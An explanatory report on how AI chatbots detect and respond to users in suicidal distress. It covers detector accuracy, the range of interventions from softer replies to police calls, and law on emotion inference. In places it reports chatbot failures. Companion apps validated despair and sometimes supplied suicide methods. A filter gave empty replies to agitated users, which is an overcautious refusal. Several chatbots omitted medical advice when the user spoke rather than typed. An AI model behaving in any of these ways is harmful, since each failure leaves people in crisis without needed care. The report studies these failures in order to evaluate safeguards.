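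When researchers observe no failures in *n* cases, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Here, that means fewer than 0.5% of conversations contained a risk and received no resources. But only 1% of the sampled conversations contained any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that about half of the conversations with a risk received no resources.

The auditing model's precision of 54.5% also depends on that 1% base rate. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be

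0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.0084 × 0.9985) = 15%.

### Specificity can change too

That calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a detector's specificity stays the same in a new population. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for Cerebral, an American online mental-health provider. The detector discards messages that contain none of 275 crisis-related words and phrases, scores the rest, and sends likely crises to specialists. A crisis could involve suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury or domestic violence.

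| | Selected test messages | One month of real use |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 481 | 102,471 |
| Base rate | 33% | 0.55% |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 12% | about 99.7% |
| Precision | 35% | 66% |

If specificity had stayed at 12%, precision in real use would have been below 1%. Precision instead rose to 66% because the non-crisis messages were much easier to recognise than in the first test. To collect enough crises for that test, the researchers had taken many messages from the week before a patient's recorded crisis, so even the non-crisis messages often sounded bleak. In real use, the detector mostly received ordinary messages such as "Thanks for helping me meet with someone".

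ChatGPT's users also send mostly ordinary messages, such as questions about recipes and code, so a detector might have a higher specificity there than on a mental-health app. A detector with Cerebral's figures would have a precision of about 35% at a base rate of 0.15%. But the remaining false alarms would mainly involve people who write about painful subjects for other reasons, such as novelists, nurses and the recently bereaved.

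Cerebral's reported sensitivity may be too high. The researchers counted an unflagged message as harmless unless staff had reported it as a crisis through the usual channels, so a crisis that staff also overlooked would not have counted as a missed case.

### Second checks and human reviewers

A second check can greatly improve precision if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two detectors each have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, their errors are independent, and the system acts only when both flag a user. Together they would find 90% of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flag about 80,000 others, for a precision of 93%. If the second detector always made the same mistakes as the first, precision would stay at 12%.

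*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tests detectors for risky behaviour in chatbots' replies, such as claiming to have a physical body. A simple classifier's flags were correct 65.6% of the time, and those of a language model working alone 88.4%. When the language model confirmed a simpler classifier's flags, 96.6% of the confirmed flags were correct, and the language model had to make about 97% fewer judgments. The researchers checked only flagged replies, so they could not tell how many cases the detectors missed.

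Human reviewers can also serve as a second check, as they do before OpenAI notifies a user's trusted contact. But reviewing 9.1 million flags a week at five minutes each would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that OpenAI has too few reviewers to keep up with the disturbing messages people send to ChatGPT.

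Staffing therefore influences where organisations set thresholds. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* reports that health systems consider their capacity and the intervention's effectiveness as well as the model's accuracy. They may flag the 1% or 5% of visits with the highest risk scores. This keeps the workload steady, but in a week when more people are in danger, more of them will be missed.

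A correct flag can also fail to reach anyone. Parents receive notifications only after linking their account to their teenager's (Common Sense Media, *ChatGPT for Teens*). If half of teenagers had linked accounts and the system detected 80% of serious cases, 40% of serious cases would lead to a notice, or fewer if later steps also failed. Chakarian (2026) covers a report that ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards had not alerted parents.

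### When a flag justifies an action

Whether a precision of 12% is good enough depends on what happens next. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a true case, compared with doing nothing, and *C* the harm of acting on a false one. If the probability of danger is *P*, acting does more good than harm on average when *PB* is greater than (1 − *P*)*C*. Rearranging gives the rule

act if *P* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

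For a crisis-line banner, *C* is small. Suppose showing the banner to a person in danger does 500 times as much good as showing it needlessly does harm. The threshold is then 1/501, or about 0.2%. A flag with a 12% chance of being right easily justifies the banner. The base rate of 0.15% is just below the threshold, so the rule would not support showing the banner to every user, but fairly weak evidence of danger would be enough to justify it.

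A mistaken call to the police can do serious harm. Suppose the benefit of a call in a true case is only twice the harm in a false one. The threshold for calling is then a one-in-three chance of danger, so 12% is far too low. These ratios are illustrations, and realistic ones depend on evidence about the effects of banners and police visits.

OpenAI's published criteria are stricter for more serious actions. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI may notify parents after its system and human reviewers find "possible signs of acute distress". It contacts the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI does not express either standard as a probability. It applies the standard for contacting the police flexibly because a user may not reveal the target, means or timing of an attack.

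The police standard would be very hard for an automated detector to meet alone. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning serious violence and the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. To reach one in three, human reviewers would have to find evidence that raised the odds of danger about fiftyfold.

The rule applies to each person's own probability, which can be very different from the average precision across all flags. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* shows how much this matters in its results for a model that predicted suicide in the week after patients left hospital.

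| Patients flagged | Share of suicides found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by risk score | 41% | 0.19% |
| Top 10% | 65% | 0.15% |
| Top 20% | 79% | 0.09% |

Among the patients added by lowering the threshold from the top 10% to the top 20%, only about 1 in 3,000 died by suicide that week. The decision to lower the threshold should depend on this figure, because the other patients would receive the intervention anyway. The fall in overall precision, from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 1,100, seems slight because it includes those other patients.

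Some psychiatrists think suicide prediction is too inaccurate to guide any intervention. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) cite a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false alarms and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They argue that services should instead try to give every patient adequate care.

The false alarms alone do not justify this conclusion, because a low precision can be enough for a cheap and helpful action. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic study of primary care in the United States. A model predicting suicide deaths was cost-effective at a precision of 0.07% if the intervention was safety planning and telephone calls, and at 0.2% if it was cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more. Pokorny's 3.7% is well above both, although his patients were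 different and health economists' cost estimates leave out some harms, such as a loss of trust.

The missed cases are a better argument for Nielssen and colleagues' position. If most people who die are in the low-risk group, a service that reserves good care for flagged patients will fail them. A chatbot's ordinary replies should therefore also be safe for users the system has not flagged.

### Calibration

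The decision rule works only if about 5% of the messages given a 5% probability are real crises. At Cerebral, the researchers asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussion, the group settled on 20. That makes *B* 20 times *C* in the rule, so the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. But the model was poorly calibrated on the researchers' labelled messages, and they used a threshold of 1% instead.

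In real use, the model tended to overestimate the risk. On average, it overstated the odds of a crisis about fourfold, so a stated 20% meant roughly 6%. The main reason was probably the training data, in which 32% of messages were crises. Among real messages that passed the word filter, only 5.4% were. If nothing else changes, developers can correct for such a difference by multiplying the model's odds by

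[*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)] / [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)],

where *p*₁ is the base rate in training and *p*₂ the base rate in use. For Cerebral this factor is about 0.12, so a stated 50% would become 11%. That would have been too large a correction, since the model overstated the odds by a factor of four rather than eight. The kind of messages had changed as well as the base rate, so developers also need to check predictions against outcomes in real use.

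Swaminathan and colleagues accept the overestimates because they cause extra false alarms rather than missed crises, and a specialist reads every flagged message. The same error would be much worse if a flag led directly to a police call. A stated probability of 40% would pass a threshold of one in three even though the true probability was about 14%.

Scores can also be too low. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and the company was adjusting the thresholds. Adjusting them helps if the scores are consistently too low. But if the classifier gives a coded message about suicide a lower score than a joke about homework, no threshold can catch the message without also flagging the joke.

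### Drift after deployment

A detector that is well calibrated at launch can drift, becoming less accurate as its users, their language or the product changes. Cerebral's word filter missed crisis messages containing phrases its makers had not listed, such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". New slang creates more such gaps, and users who learn that certain words trigger an alert may avoid those words.

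Drift is hard to notice when true cases are rare. Over Cerebral's month of real use, daily precision ranged from 48% to 85%, but chance could explain this variation because the system flagged only about 27 messages a day. At that volume, a detector's daily precision would usually fall between about 48% and 84% even if its underlying precision stayed at 66%. To reliably detect a fall from 66% to 56%, the company would need roughly 370 flagged messages from before the change and as many from after it, or about two weeks of each.

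Missed cases are even harder to monitor because reviewers normally see only what the system flags. A company can find them by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations, as in the Ash audit. But at a base rate of 0.15%, a sample of 600 would contain about one true case.

The definition of a case may also change. OpenAI warns that its later estimates may not be comparable with earlier ones, because it keeps revising its measurement tools and its guides to what counts as a worrying conversation. If the share of flagged users doubled, outsiders could not tell whether more people were in danger or the company had adopted a broader definition.

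### Repeated checks of the same user

False flags add up when the same user is checked every week, as they do over the messages of a long conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of users a week and its errors are independent, 41% of users who are never in danger will receive at least one false flag in a year. At a specificity of 99.86%, where a flag in a single week is as likely to be right as wrong, the figure is still 7%.

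A user's errors are unlikely to be independent from week to week. A novelist who writes about suicide may trigger the detector every week, while someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets never does. In the extreme case, the same 1% of users would be falsely flagged every week, 52 times a year each. The total number of false alarms would be the same, but far fewer people would be affected. A company that reports only its weekly false-alarm rate does not reveal how many different people it wrongly flags over a year.

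Repeated checks also find more true cases. If a detector has a 60% chance each week of detecting that someone is in danger, again with independent errors, it has a 97% chance of doing so within four weeks. Combining evidence from different weeks can help further, and OpenAI introduced safety summaries for this purpose. However, such summaries make errors less independent, because a mistake in the summary of one conversation can make a false alarm more likely in the next. The system may then count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

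A system can limit false alarms by waiting for a second flag before taking a serious step. In the example with a 1% weekly false-alarm rate and independent errors, requiring flags in two different weeks would reduce the share of safe users affected in a year from 41% to about 10%. But the system would take no serious step for someone who mentions a plan once and acts on it that night.

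## What interventions do when the inference is right and when it is wrong

Waiting for a second flag makes sense only before a step that is hard to undo, such as a police visit. It isn't needed before switching to a gentle tone, which an assistant can drop in its next message. The table lists eight interventions, roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Intervention | Harm of a false alarm | Harm of a miss | Reversible? |
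|---|---|---|---|
| Softer reply | The user feels patronised | A distressed user gets a brisk answer | Yes |
| Question about safety | A brief interruption | Nobody finds out about the danger | Yes |
| Crisis line | Clutter, or a feeling of being brushed off | The user doesn't learn whom to call | Mostly |
| Stricter model | The user loses the model they chose | A less careful model handles a crisis | Yes |
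| Refusal | A nurse or novelist gets no answer | Someone learns a method of suicide | Mostly |
| Human review | A stranger reads a private conversation | Nobody corrects the detector | No |
| Notice to a relative or friend | A family panics or learns a secret | People who could help don't know | No |
| Emergency services | Police arrive at a safe person's door | Nobody comes in time | No |

### Softer replies

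OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to use supportive, empathic language when someone writes about hurting themselves. Most current chatbots do this well. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the messages of a user in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. A clinician wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, and a panel of three language models checked the replies against them. The median model met 85% of the criteria for compassion but only 46% of those for de-escalation, so many replies were kind but did not calm the situation.

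Warmth can also do harm when it extends to agreeing with a user's despair. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated 960 conversations with users who were considering or planning suicide. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per 20-turn conversation, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care. Four general chatbots averaged 5.0, with GPT-5.5 at 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 1.4. A single language model counted the behaviours, and experts checked the study's definitions but not the counts, so the large gap is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

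Both studies used simulated users, so neither shows whether a softer reply improves what happens to a real person.

### Asking the user

A chatbot can also ask the user directly whether they are thinking about suicide. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites clinical research in which asking did not cause suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them. It also cites a review of nearly 50 years of prevention research, which found that interventions addressing suicide explicitly worked better than those that avoided it. This evidence comes from people talking to clinicians, and a chatbot's question may have a different effect.

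A question costs little if the detector was wrong, and the answer can greatly change the probability of danger. Suppose a flag has a 12% chance of being right, as in the earlier ChatGPT example. Suppose also that half of the people in danger deny it when asked, which is roughly the rate of denial that Obegi's review found among people who later died by suicide. If nobody who is safe says yes, an admission settles the matter. After a denial, the probability of danger is

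(0.12 × 0.5) / (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88) = 6.4%.

A denial halves the risk but leaves it far above the 0.15% base rate. By the decision rule in the previous section, the system should still show a crisis line banner after a denial but should not call the police. Asking first is therefore most useful before intrusive steps, where it can prevent serious mistakes, and less useful before the banner, which the system should show either way.

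Asking the user has limits. Someone whose violent partner is in the room cannot answer freely, and someone who has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance more than a conversation. A user who says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice may repeat it when asked.

Chatbots don't always keep a conversation open long enough to ask the user questions. Judd and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further discussion as the risk factors accumulated. The researchers warn that users may experience this as dismissal or abandonment. They tested only one model, now old, but clinical guidelines recommend the opposite pattern.

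### Crisis lines

ChatGPT directs users who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory elsewhere. By late 2026, such referrals had become nearly universal. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations. Of the chatbots' first replies, 99.7% recommended outside help and 72.6% also asked about the user's safety.

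In DistressBench, models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 replies, but 35.3% of those replies omitted at least one action that the clinician had specified, such as naming the right crisis service. Even the strongest model's rate was 15.9%.

The researchers examined 200 of the incomplete cases and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. In the other 5.5%, it offered no route at any point in the conversation, which works out at about 2% of all the cases in which a model recognised the crisis. The usual failure was generic or partial advice. Longer replies also scored higher, partly because they have room to meet more criteria, so a short reply may score lower even if a frightened person would find it easier to read.

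Better emotion detection would not close this gap, because the models had already recognised the crisis. The models' lack of ability also explains little of it. Rein and colleagues later showed 22 of the models their own reply beside one that met a criterion theirs had failed. For 85% of the lost score, the model could tell which reply met the criterion when it was given the criterion's wording, but did not choose that reply as the better message when it wasn't. In many cases, the models justified leaving out the specific help. This suggests that developers could improve the replies by specifying which actions they want, as in Mangla's voice scenarios.

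### Needless banners and missed suicides

A common defence of sensitive detectors is that one missed suicide outweighs a great many needless banners. In the earlier ChatGPT example, the system raised about seven false alarms for every correct flag. If a banner led one in 100 people in danger to get help they would not otherwise have sought, the company would show about 700 needless banners for each person it helped. That still seems worthwhile, since a banner takes a second or two to dismiss.

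The defence is weaker for other interventions. If notices to parents had the same accuracy and success rate as a banner, 700 families would receive a false alarm about their child for each child helped. A notice might work more often, but it would have to work far more often to justify so many false alarms.

The defence also assumes that the banner does some good. The figure of one in 100 is invented, because nobody seems to have measured how many chatbot users contact a crisis line after seeing a banner. Nepal and colleagues cite discouraging evidence from other settings. Only a minority of people who see crisis-line information while searching online about suicide make a call. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but not, on average, behaviour, and willingness to get help tends to fall as symptoms get worse. A banner may be worth showing at these rates,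 but a company shouldn't count everyone who sees one as protected.

### When the user declines help

Because many people turn down a referral, how the chatbot responds to a refusal also matters. In Nepal and colleagues' scripts, the simulated user refused each suggestion of outside help, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Each script continued until the chatbot stopped suggesting help or the user had refused ten times.

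The chatbots had responded almost identically to the first disclosure, but they differed in how long they persisted after refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version persisted less, and in OpenAI's two lines persistence fell by about half.

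A chatbot can keep repeating a referral without giving good care. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but once the user changed the subject to medieval history, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Suicide-prevention courses for the public teach people to find out what is stopping someone from accepting help. The chatbots did this in only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2%). A user who refuses to call because they can't afford treatment needs a different answer from one who fears being sent to hospital.

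The chatbots that stopped sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support. This could keep a person talking while they are in danger, or it could replace people who might help for longer. The study cannot show which, because its user followed a script and nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. It also tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add.

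The severity of the disclosure made less difference than the choice of chatbot. When the user had expressed an intent to die, rather than a passive wish to be dead, the chatbots continued through only 1.26 more refusals on average. However, their odds of returning to the referral after the change of subject were about 10 times higher.

### ChatGPT's switch to stricter models

OpenAI announced the best-known intervention based on inferred emotion on 2 September 2025. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. OpenAI planned to have the router send sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

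By the end of the month, the trigger had become much broader than acute distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a router that might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". That description covers a happy message about a wedding or a question about a relative's will. The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

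The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users received no notice of the switch. It also described one user's technical review, which found that the router often redirected harmless personal prompts, as well as questions about the model's persona or awareness. Nobody has published the router's false-alarm rate, so these reports show that false alarms occurred but not how common they were.

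Many users objected, and some called the system patronising. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers". Some adults objected to losing a model they had chosen and, in many cases, paid for. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. OpenAI could have kept the switch and fixed the secrecy with a visible label, which would also have let users report mistakes.

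On 3 October, OpenAI updated the default model itself, and it published the results on 27 October. The automated scores in the table are the percentage of replies that complied with OpenAI's guides in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations per category. These scores compare the updated GPT-5 with the 15 August version, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

| Category | Automated score, before | Automated score, after | Fall in failures, automated | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians |
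|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the starting scores do not mean that ChatGPT failed 73% of users with signs of psychosis. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies in real traffic fell by 65% for the first two categories and about 80% for emotional reliance.

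The clinicians also found improvements, but smaller ones than automated scoring showed. The comparison is imperfect because the test conversations differed, and because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o while automated scoring used the August GPT-5 as the baseline. But OpenAI had earlier reported that the August GPT-5 gave fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, so one would expect the clinicians to find the larger improvement, at least for psychosis and mania. One likely explanation for why they didn't is that OpenAI trained the model on the same guides it used for automated scoring, while the clinicians also applied their own standards.

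These gains also came from retraining the default model, so they are not evidence that switching models helps. To show that, OpenAI would need to compare the replies switched users received with those their original model would have given, and it has published no such comparison. Retraining does not require a separate decision about who is distressed, so a user the router misses still gets a more careful reply.

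In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to a reasoning model for complicated questions (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*). It is unclear whether signs of distress still triggered a switch for these users. OpenAI's 2026 announcements focused on other safeguards, including the safety summaries and notices to other people.

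### Do automated judges agree with clinicians?

Clinicians often disagree about which replies are acceptable. Those who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. How far this exceeds chance depends on how common undesirable replies were. If half of the replies were undesirable, 74% agreement would give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.48. If one in five were, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.19. A compliance score of 92% therefore measures how well the model follows one company's written standard, not the share of replies that clinicians would accept.

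A more specific standard can produce better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested this for VERA-MH, an open-source safety evaluation, by simulating 90 conversations between three general chatbots and language models playing users. Three clinicians rated each conversation with a detailed form covering whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept within its limits as an AI. Their ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. A language model using the same form agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81.

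DistressBench supports this result. Its panel of three automated judges agreed with individual clinicians at an average kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 between the clinicians. The panel has an advantage because a majority vote cancels out some individual errors. Automated judges can evidently apply a clear rubric about as consistently as clinicians, which makes it practical to test every new model.

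Consistent ratings do not show that the rubric is right, however. All six clinicians in the VERA-MH study and every member of the research team worked for Spring Health, a mental health company. The clinicians gave mixed ratings to the realism of the simulated users, and the researchers tested chatbots that are now old. Most importantly, neither study shows that people have better outcomes with chatbots that score well. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that their total score matched clinicians' overall judgment of a reply.

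VERA-MH also rates failing to respond to a possible sign of suicide as "high potential for harm", and flagging a risk where none exists as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". These ratings are sensible for a reply or a banner, but would be wrong for a notice to someone's parents.

### Refusals and silence

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for methods of suicide and to offer crisis resources instead. Failing to recognize that a user is suicidal can be fatal. Liao and colleagues found that when simulated users were planning suicide, companion apps sometimes gave harmful methods and instructions or moved the user closer to acting. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over many messages, so ChatGPT might name a hotline at first and later give an answer that broke the company's rules. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than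 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

One model in DistressBench returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. It did so in 34.2% of the conversations with an escalating pattern, where the user was agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The filter seems to have reacted to distress rather than danger, and Rein and colleagues conclude that safety filters can target the wrong signal. A test that only checked whether the model avoided harmful content would count every empty reply as a success, even though the model had refused to talk at all instead of just declining a dangerous request.

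### Speaking instead of typing

A system may also protect a user less when they speak than when they type. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four chatbots the same account of a fight that ended when the user fell down stairs and hit their head. The researchers typed the account in one condition and played recordings of it by ten speakers in another, collecting 30 replies from each chatbot in each condition. They counted the replies that directed the user to medical care, which British guidance on head injuries supports.

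| Chatbot | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

Chance could produce a difference as large as Claude's or Gemini's about one time in 20, but not one as large as Grok's. Grok expressed sympathy in all 30 spoken replies, so it detected that something was wrong, but it usually left out the most important advice.

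Shorter replies explain only part of the difference. Spoken replies from Claude, Gemini and Grok were much shorter than their typed ones, and replies without the medical advice tended to be especially short. But GPT's replies had nearly the same median length in both conditions (113 and 118 words), and it omitted the advice in nine spoken replies. Speech recognition is not the main problem either, since all four companies' models gave the advice every time they received the spoken account through a developer interface. That comparison is less direct, because the interface used different models, and Claude received a transcript with voice measurements instead of the recording.

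The result comes from a single story, and the coding is debatable. In one published example, the coders counted a remark that the injuries "sound concerning" as medical advice, although it does not tell the user to do anything. If they were often this generous, the true gap could be larger. The study also differs from the tests in which voice systems ignored crying, because the user's words described the injury and the chatbots did not have to infer the need for help from the voice.

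### Human review, parents and trusted contacts

On 29 September 2025, OpenAI introduced its notices to parents, which human reviewers must approve first. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company accepted that some alarms would be false but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. This applies the argument about missed suicides to a much more intrusive step. Human review makes alerting parents more defensible by removing some false alarms, but it also lets a stranger read the conversation.

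The system has since expanded. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, notices are on by default once a parent and teenager link their accounts, and OpenAI tells parents if it bans a teenager's account over conversations about violence. Parents can't read the chats. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

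A test in October 2026 suggests that missed cases are a bigger problem than false alarms. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alerts arrived. If the accounts were independent, zero alerts from 13 of them would put the true alert rate in such cases below about 21%, with 95% confidence. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total, presumably from other accounts.

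OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The test cannot show whether the detector missed the messages or human reviewers saw them and decided against an alert, perhaps because the messages looked like a test. Either way, the parent gets no alert. A parent who trusts the feature may take this as a sign that all is well, so an unreliable alert system could be worse than having none.

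Since May 2026, adults have had a similar option called Trusted Contact. OpenAI requires the contact to accept the role in advance, so a notice should not come as a complete surprise. Before reviewers decide whether to send one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert their contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. This warning is useful because the user can then reach out first or explain that the system's inference is wrong. The steps OpenAI lists for parental notices do not include such a warning to the teenager.

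The feature can help only people who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that its reporter and several other ChatGPT users had never heard of it from the app, and that a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. As of September 2026, it did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside said that people in her organisation's peer-support groups, who had experienced suicidal thoughts, wanted an option like this to set up while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and that those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to name a contact.

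The death of a 29-year-old woman shows how much could depend on this reluctance. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A notice from Trusted Contact might have given one of them a chance to help, but the feature did not exist then, and someone hiding her thoughts from everyone close to her might not have signed up. She might also have stopped confiding in ChatGPT if she had known it could alert them.

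There is no published evidence yet on whether notices to parents or trusted contacts prevent self-harm.

### Emergency services

OpenAI's policy of contacting the police applies to danger to others. In August 2025, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month, it began working on an exception for teenagers, under which it might contact emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

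This caution has a downside when the inference is right, because an adult who has already taken an overdose and has no trusted contact will only get encouragement to call for help. When the inference is wrong, an unexpected visit from armed police can be frightening or dangerous, and the user cannot dismiss it as they would a banner. No company seems to have published how many such referrals it makes, how many are mistaken or what happens afterwards, so the right threshold for this step is largely a guess.

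### Hidden feelings, privacy and persuasion

Interventions may also affect people the system never flags. If users learn that sad messages lead to a stricter model or a call to their parents, some may hide their feelings. The detector would then become less accurate, and those users would lose a place to talk. This is plausible, since research cited by Judd and colleagues found that people use chatbots for mental health support partly because the conversation feels private and free of stigma. No study seems to have measured whether safety interventions make chatbot users disclose less.

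A company could run such a study by announcing a new type of notice to a random half of its consenting adult users, then comparing how often each half mentions suicidal thoughts in an anonymous survey and to the chatbot. If the two halves gave similar survey answers but the informed half mentioned suicidal thoughts less often to the chatbot, the notices would be discouraging users from disclosing these thoughts.

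Users who lose trust might also move to another product. If a teenager left ChatGPT for a companion app to avoid parental notices, Liao and colleagues' results suggest that the app could be considerably more harmful. Nobody has shown how often this happens, and the angry reaction to model switching is weak evidence that users leave, since people who complain about a product often keep using it.

The loss of privacy is more certain because it follows from the design. A human reviewer reads sensitive material even when the flag turns out to be false. A relative who receives a notice without a transcript still learns that self-harm came up, which may be what the user most wanted to keep private, and removing that relative as a trusted contact later does not undo the disclosure.

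A record of when someone feels lonely or desperate would also help anyone trying to sell them something or keep them online. Research that Liao and colleagues cite has documented emotional manipulation and designs that maximise engagement in companion apps, so the motive and the means exist. But there seems to be no public evidence that a company has used a safety detector's output for advertising or persuasion. Companies could reduce the risk by storing these records separately, deleting them quickly and barring other teams from using them. OpenAI takes a step in this direction by keeping safety summaries out of ChatGPT's general memory.

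## Laws that forbid emotion inference and laws that require it

Companies chose most of these interventions themselves, but some laws now limit when AI systems may infer emotions or require them to respond to distress. The European Union bans emotion inference in some settings and regulates it in others. China requires companion services to respond to users' extreme moods. California and New York require companion services to respond to talk of suicide, and Illinois forbids therapists from letting AI detect emotions.

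### The European ban

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural traits, such as their face, the sound of their voice or their typing rhythm.

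Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, which explains the ban, cites "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of these systems. These match three of the four tests that Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions. The recital also cites the risk of discrimination and intrusion, and the unequal power between employers and workers or schools and students.

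Only the last of these reasons explains why the ban stops at work and school. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger, even though the software could be equally inaccurate for both. Similarly, anyone may choose to use a language-learning app that infers emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it.

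The guidelines define a workplace broadly. The ban protects job applicants, trainees, volunteers and self-employed people as well as staff, and it covers online work. EU countries can also pass stricter laws to protect workers.

### How narrow the exceptions are

The Commission limits the medical exception to real medical uses. A therapeutic system must be a medical device with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU requirements. Software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions can qualify. General monitoring of stress or wellbeing can't qualify, nor can a system for detecting burnout or depression among staff or students.

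The safety exception covers only threats to life and health, so an employer cannot use it to prevent theft or fraud. An employer may measure the stress of someone who operates dangerous machines if high stress would create a specific danger, but may not use the data to assess that person's performance. Any permitted use must be strictly necessary, with limits on how long it lasts and how many people it covers. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive measure would work as well. The guidelines suggest getting a written expert opinion in advance.

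Suppose an employer offers staff a voice assistant that infers despair from their voices and shows a crisis line. Preventing suicide protects life, so the employer could invoke the safety exception. That argument would probably fail if the assistant monitored everyone continuously, because the guidelines reject general stress monitoring and the detection of depression. Asking users how they are would also be less intrusive.

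The guidelines set no minimum accuracy for either exception. The necessity test may exclude very poor systems, since a detector that is usually wrong is hard to defend as necessary for anyone's safety.

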